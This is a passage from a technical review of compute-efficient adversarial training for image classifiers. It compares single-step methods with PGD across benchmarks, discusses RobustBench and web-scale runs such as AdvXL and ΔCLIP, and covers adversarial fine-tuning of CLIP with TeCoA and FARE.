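| FGSM-RS-CS | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 10,000 | 6.64 |
| FGSM-RS | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 | 4.56 |
| N-FGSM | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 | 4.56 |
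| Free | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 8,293 | 4.57 |
| LIET | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| FGSM-PGI | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| NuAT | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 15,309 | 6.58 |
| GradAlign | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| PGD | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 28,575 | 4.47 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 28,573 | 4.56 |

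NuAT falls from second place on CIFAR-10 to last on both of the other datasets. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 14.39 points across seeds. Much of this probably comes from the penalty's usual strength, which is too high for datasets with many classes, though Pan and Yao treat it as instability on harder tasks. In *SORA*'s tests on CIFAR-100 with a PreAct ResNet-18, NuAT reached 22.13%, the best result of any single-step method and less than a point behind PGD-10. It was still fragile, averaging 2.54% with a WideResNet-28.

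The robust accuracy of GAT, which also penalizes changes in the outputs, drops from 49.15% on CIFAR-10 to 22.06% on CIFAR-100 and 11.33% on Tiny-ImageNet. Its clean accuracy stays unusually high on all three datasets, with 57.33% on Tiny-ImageNet against 48.07% for PGD with averaged weights. The method of Kim and colleagues, which checks several points along each step, shows the same pattern, with the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet but only 18.83% and 11.94% under AutoAttack. Pan and Yao write that the ranking is broadly the same on all three datasets, which is true of most methods but not of these two.

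FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest method on CIFAR-10 and the second fastest on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM takes 18% less time than FGSM-RS-CS and is just as robust. Free training does relatively worse as the task gets harder, and on Tiny-ImageNet it is almost 3 points behind FGSM-RS with about the same training time.

FGSM-MEP-CS, with its stored perturbations, needs 21.21 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, which nearly fills a 24 GB graphics card. LIET is slightly more robust than FGSM-MEP-CS and FGSM-PGI, and needs about as much memory as plain FGSM.

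### Do single-step methods match PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods "can match or even surpass" PGD training with much less compute. Whether this holds depends on the PGD baseline. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 low-compute methods do better than PGD without weight averaging, although Free training leads by only 0.01 points. None does better than PGD with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and only LIET does on Tiny-ImageNet.

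PGD with weight averaging is the fairer baseline. Pan and Yao say they applied averaging to every method, but this can't be true of plain PGD, because PGD with averaging has its own row. On CIFAR-10, peak memory is 1.30 GB for plain PGD and 1.39 GB for PGD with averaging, FGSM, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM. The same difference of 0.09 GB appears on Tiny-ImageNet. The single-step methods therefore probably kept an averaged copy of the weights, and plain PGD didn't. Pan's later paper also describes the average as part of the benchmark's protocol.

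LIET comes closest to PGD with averaged weights across the three datasets. The next table shows LIET's result minus PGD's, in percentage points:

| Dataset | AutoAttack | Standard error | Clean accuracy | LIET's time as a share of PGD's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.50 | 0.12 | −1.68 | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.26 | 0.12 | −7.15 | 33% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | +0.11 | 0.11 | −3.27 | 40% |

For two methods with three seeds each and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the standard error of the difference is

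$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{3}}$$

With so few seeds, a difference must exceed about 2.8 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. PGD's lead on CIFAR-10 is about four standard errors, so it is significant. The differences on the other two datasets are not significant, so LIET's lead on Tiny-ImageNet is best read as a tie.

The larger difference is in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LIET is about as robust as PGD but misclassifies seven more unmodified images in every hundred. FGSM-PGI comes closer to PGD on that dataset, with clean accuracy 1.0 point lower and robust accuracy 0.6 points lower, but it needs far more memory on larger datasets. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Pan and Yao's: at a budget of 8/255, the best single-step methods come within about half a point of PGD's robustness in 33–40% of its training time, usually with somewhat lower clean accuracy.

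Even this comparison doesn't give the methods equal training time. PGD with averaging takes about 70 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, so it could run for 37 epochs in the 2,605 seconds LIET takes. The five-epoch average would fit easily into that run, and PGD seems to lose little from short training. The benchmark doesn't include a 37-epoch PGD run with averaging, which would be the obvious test of whether single-step training is worthwhile at this scale.

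*SORA*'s results are less favorable to single-step training. PGD-10 was more robust than every single-step method on all 15 combinations of dataset and convolutional network where it was tested. Its lead over the best single-step method ranged from 0.25 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. The lead was at most 0.4 points on the TissueMNIST kidney cells, but between 7 and 18 on PathMNIST. The training schedules were similar, so here too PGD-10 used several times as much computation as the single-step methods.

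Pan and Yao test only a perturbation budget of 8/255, at which most of the methods are stable. Larger perturbation budgets would probably widen the gap, as they did for N-FGSM in de Jorge and colleagues' tests.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Pan and Yao use label smoothing of 0.4 throughout, which with ten classes usually means a target of 64% for the correct class. A technique that every method uses can still help some more than others, although Pan and Yao argue that smoothing and weight averaging can't favor any method because all methods get them. Averaging is especially useful to a method that tends to collapse, and smoothing might help most with methods that don't already restrain the network's outputs. The benchmark has no runs without smoothing to check this against.

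The networks are also small, and no image is larger than 64 by 64 pixels. In *SORA*'s tests, single-step training often failed on larger networks. With a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS and ZeroGrad both collapsed, while PGD-10 reached 47.17% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Pan and Yao also have a conflict of interest. They helped design LIET and the three FGSM-UAP methods, which all do well in the benchmark, and the CR attack, which the benchmark uses alongside AutoAttack. Using CR doesn't seem to distort the results, since it agrees with AutoAttack to within 0.1 points for most methods and is weaker where the two differ most. On CIFAR-10, for example, ELLE has 39.77% accuracy under CR and 32.46% under AutoAttack. Tuning is a bigger concern, because researchers know best how to set up their own methods. *SORA* isn't neutral either, since it promotes a new method and one of its authors also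 worked on ZeroGrad and MultiGrad.

The most convincing results are those found in both comparisons. N-FGSM is more robust than FGSM-RS and much more consistent, GradAlign isn't worth its extra computation at 8/255, and PGD remains at or near the top. In both, several methods with good results on CIFAR-10 fail elsewhere, although the methods that fail differ.

### RobustBench and the cost of its leaders

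The best-known ranking of robust classifiers is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, describes the aim as measuring robustness as accurately as possible within a reasonable computational budget. That budget covers only testing, so entrants can use any amount of computation for training, and the leaderboard doesn't list how much they used.

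The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is 23 points higher than that of any model in Pan and Yao's benchmark. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it as number one. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models in the ranking, all published between 2018 and 2024, and names MeanSparse as the most robust. MeanSparse adds an operator to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but RobustBench places it second because another attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

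The leader's size and training data give a rough estimate of how much computation its training took. The model is a WideResNet-94-16, with 94 layers and a channel multiplier of 16. Going by its layer sizes, each pass takes nearly 100 times as much arithmetic as a pass through a ResNet-18. Its training data included 300 million synthetic images, and using each of them once would take 60 times as many image visits as 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. With an attack of the same length, training would therefore take almost 6,000 times as much computation as Pan and Yao's PGD run, turning their two hours into well over a year on the same hardware. The real figure depends on how often training used each image and how many attack steps it took, but it is clearly thousands of times beyond the scale at which researchers compare low-compute methods.

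Even testing such networks takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reduced it by attacking only a quarter of the test images and cutting the number of attack steps from 100 to 40.

The leaderboard also gives some idea of how much data and network size matter. All of the top 37 CIFAR-10 entries use extra or synthetic images, and the best entry without them reaches 58.09%. Three entries from one 2021 paper use the same 100 million synthetic images. A PreAct ResNet-18 reaches 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 reaches 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 reaches 66.10%. The smallest of these networks is 8 points more robust than PGD with averaged weights in Pan and Yao's benchmark, and the largest adds another 7.6 points. The entries and the benchmark also use different training methods, so not all of the first gain comes from data. Still, both gains are far larger than the differences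 between the better single-step methods.

The original fast methods are near the bottom of the ranking, with YOPO 78th, GradAlign 80th, FGSM-RS 82nd and Free training 83rd. Two later single-step methods, LIET and NuAT, reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack and would enter at about 75th place, ahead of the much larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD.

On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, which reaches 42.67% robust accuracy. Among ResNet-18s trained without extra data, the benchmark's best result is 27.67%, close to the 26.90% for PGD with averaged weights and 26.64% for LIET.

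The leaders' extra computation also raises clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel reports 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy is 10.7 points lower for PGD with averaged weights and 12.3 points lower for LIET, but slightly higher for the RobustBench leader, at 93.68%.

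## Adversarial training on ImageNet and web-scale data

The comparisons so far mostly use images that are 32 or 64 pixels on each side. A typical ImageNet input has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images. Shafahi and colleagues mention a 2019 run by Cihang Xie and colleagues that used 128 GPUs and a 30-step attack.

### ImageNet on four graphics cards

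Shafahi and colleagues used free training to train robust ResNet-50 models on ImageNet in about two days each, on one machine with four graphics cards. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, Free-4 gave the best robust accuracy, 43.4% under PGD-100, with 64.4% clean accuracy. Free-2 had higher clean accuracy (71.2%) but lower robust accuracy (36.3%), and Free-8 was worse than Free-4 on both measures.

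At 4/255 they also trained a ResNet-50 with PGD-2. It was 4.5 points more robust than the Free-4 ResNet-50 (36.3% against 31.8%), but training took 10,435 minutes instead of 3,016. They then used Free-4 to train the deeper ResNet-152, which reached 36.0%. They estimate that this takes 2.4 times as long as training the ResNet-50 with Free-4, or about 7,200 minutes, which is about 70% of the PGD-2 time. However, the ResNet-152 also takes longer to run after training.

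A year later, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with FGSM-RS on four graphics cards of a different model. Besides the cyclic learning rate and mixed precision, they borrowed progressive resizing from the DAWNBench competition. Training starts with large batches of small images, which take little computation, then moves to smaller batches of larger images. They ran six epochs on images resized to 160 pixels, then six at 352 pixels and three on entire images. The robust accuracy in the table was measured under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

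| Training | Budget | Clean | Robust | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| Free-4 | 2/255 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| FGSM-RS | 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
| Free-4 | 4/255 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

FGSM-RS is about as robust as Free-4 and trains 4.3 times faster, but its clean accuracy is 3.5 to 5 points lower. Part of the speedup comes from mixed precision, which the Free-4 runs in the table didn't use. With mixed precision, Free-4 takes 38.76 hours, and FGSM-RS is 3.2 times faster.

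That is almost exactly the ratio of passes, since Free-4 puts each image through 92 and FGSM-RS through 30. Progressive resizing made the average pass only slightly faster. One pass over the training set took about 10 minutes in the first phase, 27 in the second and 48 in the third, which averages 24 minutes, against 25 for Free-4. The large images at the end used up the time saved on the small ones. Resizing may still have helped the network learn in so few passes.

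Wong and colleagues also ran free training with the same techniques and the same 30 passes at 4/255. It reached at most 27.8% robust accuracy, 2.4 points below FGSM-RS. They caution that they tuned the techniques for FGSM-RS and that free training might recover with more epochs.

### Two attack steps from pretrained weights

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained newer networks, mainly vision transformers (ViTs) and ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network. Adversarial training of such networks from random weights can fail completely, so Singh et al. started from a network that already classified unmodified ImageNet photographs well. They then trained it on adversarial examples made with two steps of Auto-PGD at a budget of 4/255.

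The next table shows results for a ConvNeXt-T with 28.6 million parameters. Singh and colleagues also replaced its first layer with a short stack of small convolutions, which mainly helps against types of attack not used in training.

| Training | Passes per image | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, two steps, 50 epochs | 150 | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Pretrained start | 150 | 69.1% | 42.2% |
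| Pretrained start, heavy augmentation | 150 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| The same with one step | 100 | 71.0% | 46.4% |
| The same with two steps, 300 epochs | 900 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| The same with three steps, 300 epochs | 1,200 | 72.7% | 50.2% |

Starting from pretrained weights adds 4.6 points with no extra adversarial passes. It also makes heavy augmentation possible (mixing images, erasing parts of them and distorting colours), which adds another 5.3 points. ConvNeXt training with heavy augmentation failed when it started from random weights. The second attack step adds only 1.1 points for 50% more computation, and the third adds 0.7.

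The pass counts exclude the ordinary training that came first. Singh and colleagues point out that their one-step run needs 100 passes per image, while an earlier one-step ConvNeXt-T took 220 and reached only 44.4%. But no one had published weights for the new first layer, so they had to train the modified network on unmodified images for 100 epochs beforehand. That brings the total to 200 passes, not counting the training that produced the original weights. The saving is clearer for the unmodified ConvNeXt-T, which started from downloaded weights and reached 46.5% with 150 passes.

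The method also worked on larger networks. A ConvNeXt-B with 89 million parameters reached 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack after 50 epochs, 56.1% after 250 epochs, and 56.3% after 250 epochs with three attack steps. All the experiments together took about 20,000 A100 hours. Robust weights were also a good starting point for training at a larger perturbation budget. After 25 more epochs at 8/255, the ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2%. The best earlier network, which had a different architecture and trained from scratch at that budget for 110 epochs, reached 28.7%.

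### AdvXL: small images first

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended adversarial training from ImageNet's 1.28 million images to more than a billion. Its method, AdvXL, first trains the network for a long time on small images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-size images with PGD-3.

Small images save so much because a vision transformer's computation grows at least in proportion to the number of patches. With 14-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image has 16 × 16 = 256 patches and an 84-pixel image has 6 × 6 = 36, so a pass on the smaller image takes about a seventh of the computation.

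Wang, Li and colleagues tested how the image size in the first stage affects accuracy by training a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with different sizes. Every run ended with the same full-size stage.

| First-stage images | Relative computation | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.00 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 pixels | 0.50 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |
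| 224 pixels, three quarters of patches hidden | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels reduced robust accuracy by 2 points. Hiding random patches saved as much computation but reduced it by 8 points, presumably because shrinking an image keeps most of its content.

The number of attack steps in the first stage had little effect on robust accuracy. The finished network reached 52.5% with one step, 52.6% with two and 52.5% with three, and one step gave the best clean accuracy. In the second stage, one step gave 50.6% robust accuracy, two gave 52.3% and three gave 52.5%.

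Without the second stage, the network trained at 112 pixels had only 39.3% robust accuracy. A second stage with a one-step attack raises this by 11.3 points, and two more attack steps add another 1.9, so most of the gain comes from the full-size images and the extra training. This makes sense because, at a fixed budget per pixel, an attacker can do more damage with more pixels, and the network trains against that stronger attacker only in the second stage.

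#### Captions instead of labels

Web images come with captions instead of class labels. AdvXL handles this with part of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and it learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Wang, Li and colleagues take an already trained text encoder, freeze it and train only the image encoder. For image i with vector $u_i$ and captions with vectors $v_j$, all of length 1, the loss is

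$$-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

plus the same expression with images and captions exchanged, averaged over the minibatch. The temperature τ is a learned constant. Suppose that a minibatch has two captions, τ is 0.1, and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other. The fraction is then 0.88. An attack that changes the image until both similarities are equal lowers it to 0.5 and raises this part of the loss from 0.13 to 0.69.

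#### The largest run

The largest network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, was trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of 1.3 billion image-caption pairs. The first stage used 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels with PGD-2, or about four passes through the data. Training then used 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336 pixels with PGD-3. The network reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The AutoAttack result was 11.4 points above the previous record and took about 12 times as much computation.

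Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and the stronger attack throughout would have taken 20 times as much computation. Counting patches and passes gives the same figure if "full-size" means 336 pixels, but only about nine times if it means the more usual 224. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the smaller images in either case. Using PGD-2 instead of PGD-3 in the first stage takes three passes instead of four, which reduces computation by only a quarter.

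### Double Visual Defense: robust without ImageNet labels

AdvXL returns to ImageNet for its final training stages, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, wanted a general image encoder. It can classify images into categories it wasn't specifically trained on by comparing each image with a written description of each category. Their network, ΔCLIP, is a ViT-H/14 (roughly 630 million parameters) trained from random weights on DataComp-1B. Half the captions are the original web text and half are synthetic. The network also learns to write captions, which improved both clean and robust accuracy in early tests.

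The training has three stages:

| Image size | Samples | Attack | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 5.12 billion | PGD-2 | 4/255 |
| 224 pixels | 512 million | PGD-3 | 4/255 |
| 336 pixels | 128 million | PGD-4 | 8/255 |

This took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's machine-learning chips. ΔCLIP's later stages are much longer than AdvXL's. Measured in patches and passes, they account for nearly half of ΔCLIP's computation but less than a tenth of AdvXL's, and the whole run takes about three times as much computation as AdvXL's run with a network of the same size.

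ΔCLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels, classified 74.8% of unmodified ImageNet images correctly, and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. The 60.0% comes from running two of AutoAttack's attacks on 1,000 random images, so it has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the full ensemble could lower it slightly. AdvXL's ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% under the full AutoAttack, but it was trained on ImageNet.

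Wang, Xie and colleagues compare ΔCLIP with CLIP encoders that earlier groups had made robust through short adversarial training on ImageNet. The best of these reached 42.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet. The difference is much larger on photographs of car models, where ΔCLIP reached 88.0% and the best alternative 12.7%. On satellite images, however, ΔCLIP reached 5.0% and one of the older encoders 11.1%. ΔCLIP has an advantage throughout the comparison because the older encoders are smaller, work at a lower resolution and had far less adversarial training.

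### What more data adds

AdvXL changes the network, the data and the length of training together, so its record result doesn't show how much the data contributed. Some of the smaller runs separate these three effects. The table gives computation relative to the first row, and "samples" counts only the first stage of training.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Samples | Computation | Clean | PGD-20 |
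|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | none | 256 million | 1.0 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.0 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 2.0 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 5.2 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 256 million | 3.4 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 4.8 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 22.7 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

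ImageNet-21K has ten times as many images as the usual ImageNet. Switching to it without training longer added 1.4 points of robust accuracy, and tripling the training on it added another 2.2. The extra data seems to matter mostly because it makes longer training and larger networks worthwhile. The ViT-H was 2.2 points more robust than the ViT-L on ImageNet-21K but only 0.2 points more robust on ImageNet alone, where longer training also brought diminishing returns.

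In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic images instead of web data. They increased the number of images and the network size together and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. That is half a percentage point above AdvXL, or about 27 images if they used the standard test set of 5,000. The training loss oscillated, which led to overfitting, and they had to adjust the training to limit it.

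*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced RobustBench's leading network, fitted formulas for how robustness on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, data size and the quality of synthetic images. According to these formulas, earlier record runs had allocated computation inefficiently. A better allocation beat the previous record with 20% less training computation.

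The number of images may be a poor measure of what data contributes to robustness. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that the synthetic images behind some leading results closely resemble test images, and that training on only the most similar 1% can give about the same robustness as training on the full set. If so, part of the apparent benefit of scale comes from a small fraction of the images that are close to the test set. Web collections may well contain photographs similar to ImageNet's test images, so the same doubt applies to AdvXL.

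*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that adversarially training CLIP with a contrastive loss on web images and their real captions made it more robust than earlier methods had. Using the same loss on ImageNet images did not improve robustness or clean accuracy.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, examined whether scale improves robustness without adversarial training. They tested 36 vision models, nearly all with ordinary training, whose datasets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with a drop of 3.2 points in the attacks' success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models also tend to have larger datasets, so each figure partly reflects the effect of the other factor. The most robust model, DINOv2, was trained on a carefully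 selected dataset, and models trained on about 155 times as much web data came close but did not match it.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested visible changes such as geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style, so these results are only weak evidence about robustness within a budget ε. Ordinary training at any scale doesn't seem to help against attacks within a budget. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million images, had 0% robust accuracy on every dataset they tested.

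### Which savings survived?

The next table compares the large runs at a budget of 4/255. Computation is relative to the first row and excludes that network's ordinary pretraining. ΔCLIP's computation is estimated from the number of patches and passes, and its robust accuracy comes from the weaker test above.

| Network | Adversarial training data | Attack steps | Computation | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
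| ConvNeXt-B (Singh and colleagues) | ImageNet | 3 | 1 | 75.2% | 56.3% |
| ViT-H/14 (AdvXL) | DataComp-1B, ImageNet | 2, then 3 | 20 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | DataComp-1B, ImageNet | 2, then 3 | 32 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ViT-H/14 (ΔCLIP) | DataComp-1B | 2, 3, then 4 | about 60 | 74.8% | 60.0% |

By the same count, the largest AdvXL run took about 4,000 times as much computation as Wong and colleagues' 12-hour run. Efficient methods made it feasible for a university group with donated computing time, but it still required a very large amount of computation.

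Training on smaller images saved by far the most compute. Wong and colleagues ran 40% of their epochs on small images, while AdvXL used them for 99% of its samples. This works much better on ImageNet than it would on CIFAR-10, whose images are already low-resolution.

All of these runs used four attack steps or fewer, and on ImageNet the third step added less than a point. A few steps are probably enough partly because ImageNet models are tested with a smaller perturbation budget.

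Large-scale training still used single-step attacks, but only in part. AdvXL trained a ViT-L on 2.56 billion samples with a one-step attack, and the model reached 62.2% accuracy under PGD-20, but only after a stage with three steps. For the largest networks, Wang, Li and colleagues used two steps from the start.

Starting from pretrained weights was very useful on ImageNet, where training from random weights is unstable and good weights are free to download. The web-scale runs trained their image encoders adversarially from the start and reused or pretrained only the text encoder.

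Free training uses the same gradient computation for the attack and the weight update. None of the large runs does this, but free training remains useful to researchers who need many robust networks rather than one very good one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, used it to train 36 ImageNet architectures, from small MobileNets to vision transformers, to test how well an attack computed on one network works on another. Attacks computed on free-trained networks cut the average accuracy of other free-trained networks to 13.2%, while attacks computed on ordinary networks left it at 48.1%. All their robust networks were free-trained, so the experiment can't show whether PGD-trained networks have the same weakness.

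## Adversarial fine-tuning of pretrained models

Adversarial fine-tuning briefly applies adversarial training to a network already trained on unmodified images. Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong proposed this for ordinary image classifiers in 2020. Their learning rate schedule starts slowly and decays fast, and they reported needing as little as a tenth of the computation of adversarial training from scratch.

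Fine-tuning saves computation because it needs fewer epochs of adversarial training. PGD-7 training from random weights for 100 epochs takes 800 passes per image. Fine-tuning a pretrained network with PGD-7 for ten epochs takes 80, or 180 if we include 100 epochs of ordinary training to produce that network. As with free training, the saving is smaller against a shorter baseline, such as a 30-epoch PGD-10 run, which takes 330 passes.

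Fine-tuning saves the most computation when the starting model took a lot of it to train. The usual example is CLIP, OpenAI's model that matches images to text. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times more computation to a CLIP training run. By the sample counts in the previous section, their adversarially pretrained ΔCLIP needed about 18 billion passes, most of them on small images, while two epochs of PGD-10 fine-tuning on ImageNet take about 28 million.

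### TeCoA and FARE

CLIP classifies an image by comparing the vector from its image encoder f with the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a dog". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the classes in question. Zero-shot robust accuracy is robust accuracy on datasets not used for fine-tuning.

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced, was the first adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP. It freezes the text encoder and trains the image encoder with the usual classification loss:

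$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the scaled similarity between the attacked image's vector and the sentence for class k, and y is the correct class. The attack raises this loss and the weight update lowers it, as in ordinary adversarial training.

FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and penalizes the distance between the attacked image's new vector and the clean image's original one:

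$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \big\|f(x+\delta) - f_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Suppose vectors have three entries. The sentences for "cat" and "dog" have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third entry records the animal's colour. A clean cat photo has the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6). If an attack changes it to (0.8, 0, −0.6), the similarity to both sentences stays the same, so the TeCoA loss doesn't change, but the FARE loss rises from 0 to 1.44. TeCoA therefore protects only the information that separates the training classes, while FARE protects the whole vector, including parts that a given task may never use.

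Protecting the whole vector matters when the encoder is part of a larger system. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) explain that a FARE encoder can replace the original in a multimodal language model with little loss on clean images, whereas a TeCoA encoder makes the model worse. They also extended FARE to two larger CLIP networks and found that it still worked.

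When fine-tuning begins, the two encoders are identical, so the distance in the FARE loss is zero at the unmodified image, and so is its gradient. The attack therefore needs a random start, and its first step is probably less informative than a TeCoA step would be.

### What fine-tuning loses

The next table shows how fine-tuning on ImageNet changed a CLIP ViT-L/14, as measured by Wang, Xie and colleagues. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual positions and settings. The COCO column gives the share of images for which the model finds the right caption. The attacks in the last column are at 4/255.

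| Fine-tuning | Budget | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | COCO captions | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 56.4% | – |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 53.6% | 17.4% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 45.9% | 35.4% |

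TeCoA at 2/255 gained 4.6 points on ImageNet but lost 38 on ImageNet-A, so the ImageNet result alone would wrongly suggest that the model had improved overall. FARE loses less on the other datasets but is less robust on ImageNet.

Some of the loss in accuracy on other datasets occurs even when fine-tuning uses only clean images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* trained a smaller CLIP for ten epochs on 100,000 clean ImageNet photographs. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 59.75% to 67.19%, while its average on 14 other datasets fell from 62.03% to 60.46%. The same amount of training on image-text pairs from the web left that average at 62.14%. TeCoA lowered the average to 51.35% in the same paper, so most of the loss probably comes from the adversarial part of the training.

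### Adapters and prompts train less but attack as much

If changing the weights causes the damage, it makes sense to change fewer of them. Low-rank adapters freeze each large weight matrix W and train a small correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 768-by-768 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 589,824 numbers and an adapter with r = 8 trains 12,288. Prompt tuning changes even less, as sixteen learned word vectors of 512 numbers each come to 8,192. The adversarial version, as *Finetune Like You Pretrain* describes it, learns prompts that match attacked images to their correct labels.

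None of this reduces the computation needed for the attack. Each PGD step needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, which requires a full forward and backward pass through the image encoder, even if its weights are frozen.

Little compute is left to save, by a rough count. If a forward pass through the image encoder takes 1 unit of compute, the backward pass takes 1 unit for the gradients passed between layers and 1 more for the weight gradients. An attack step skips the weight gradients, so it takes 2 units. The weight update takes 3 units with full fine-tuning, about 2 with adapters, and 1 with text prompts, which need no backward pass through the image encoder. The table applies these counts to a CLIP ViT-B/32 with adapters on the four attention matrices in each of its 12 blocks.

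| Method | Trained numbers | Cost, no attack | Cost, PGD-2 | Cost, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88 million | 3 | 7 | 23 |
| Adapters, r = 8 | 0.6 million | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| Text prompts | 8,192 | 1 | 5 | 21 |

Adapters save a third of the computation in ordinary fine-tuning, but only 14% with PGD-2 and 4% with PGD-10. The prompt row also omits the text encoder's computation. TeCoA can compute its class vectors once and reuse them, but learned prompts change after every update, so each minibatch requires a new forward and backward pass through the text encoder for every class sentence, of which ImageNet has 1,000.

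Adapters also save only some of the memory used in adversarial fine-tuning. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, measured 14 GB of memory use for TeCoA on a ViT-B/32 with minibatches of 128. With 32-bit numbers, the weight gradients and the optimiser's momentum take about 0.7 GB of that, or 5%. Adapters would remove nearly all of this 5% and let the program discard some intermediate results, but it must still keep those it needs to backpropagate through the non-linear operations.

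Training fewer weights may preserve more of the pretrained model, which is the better argument for doing it. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, training the text encoder along with the image encoder lowered zero-shot robust accuracy from 37.74% to 33.89% and clean accuracy from 55.84% to 53.81%.

### Richer text and web data

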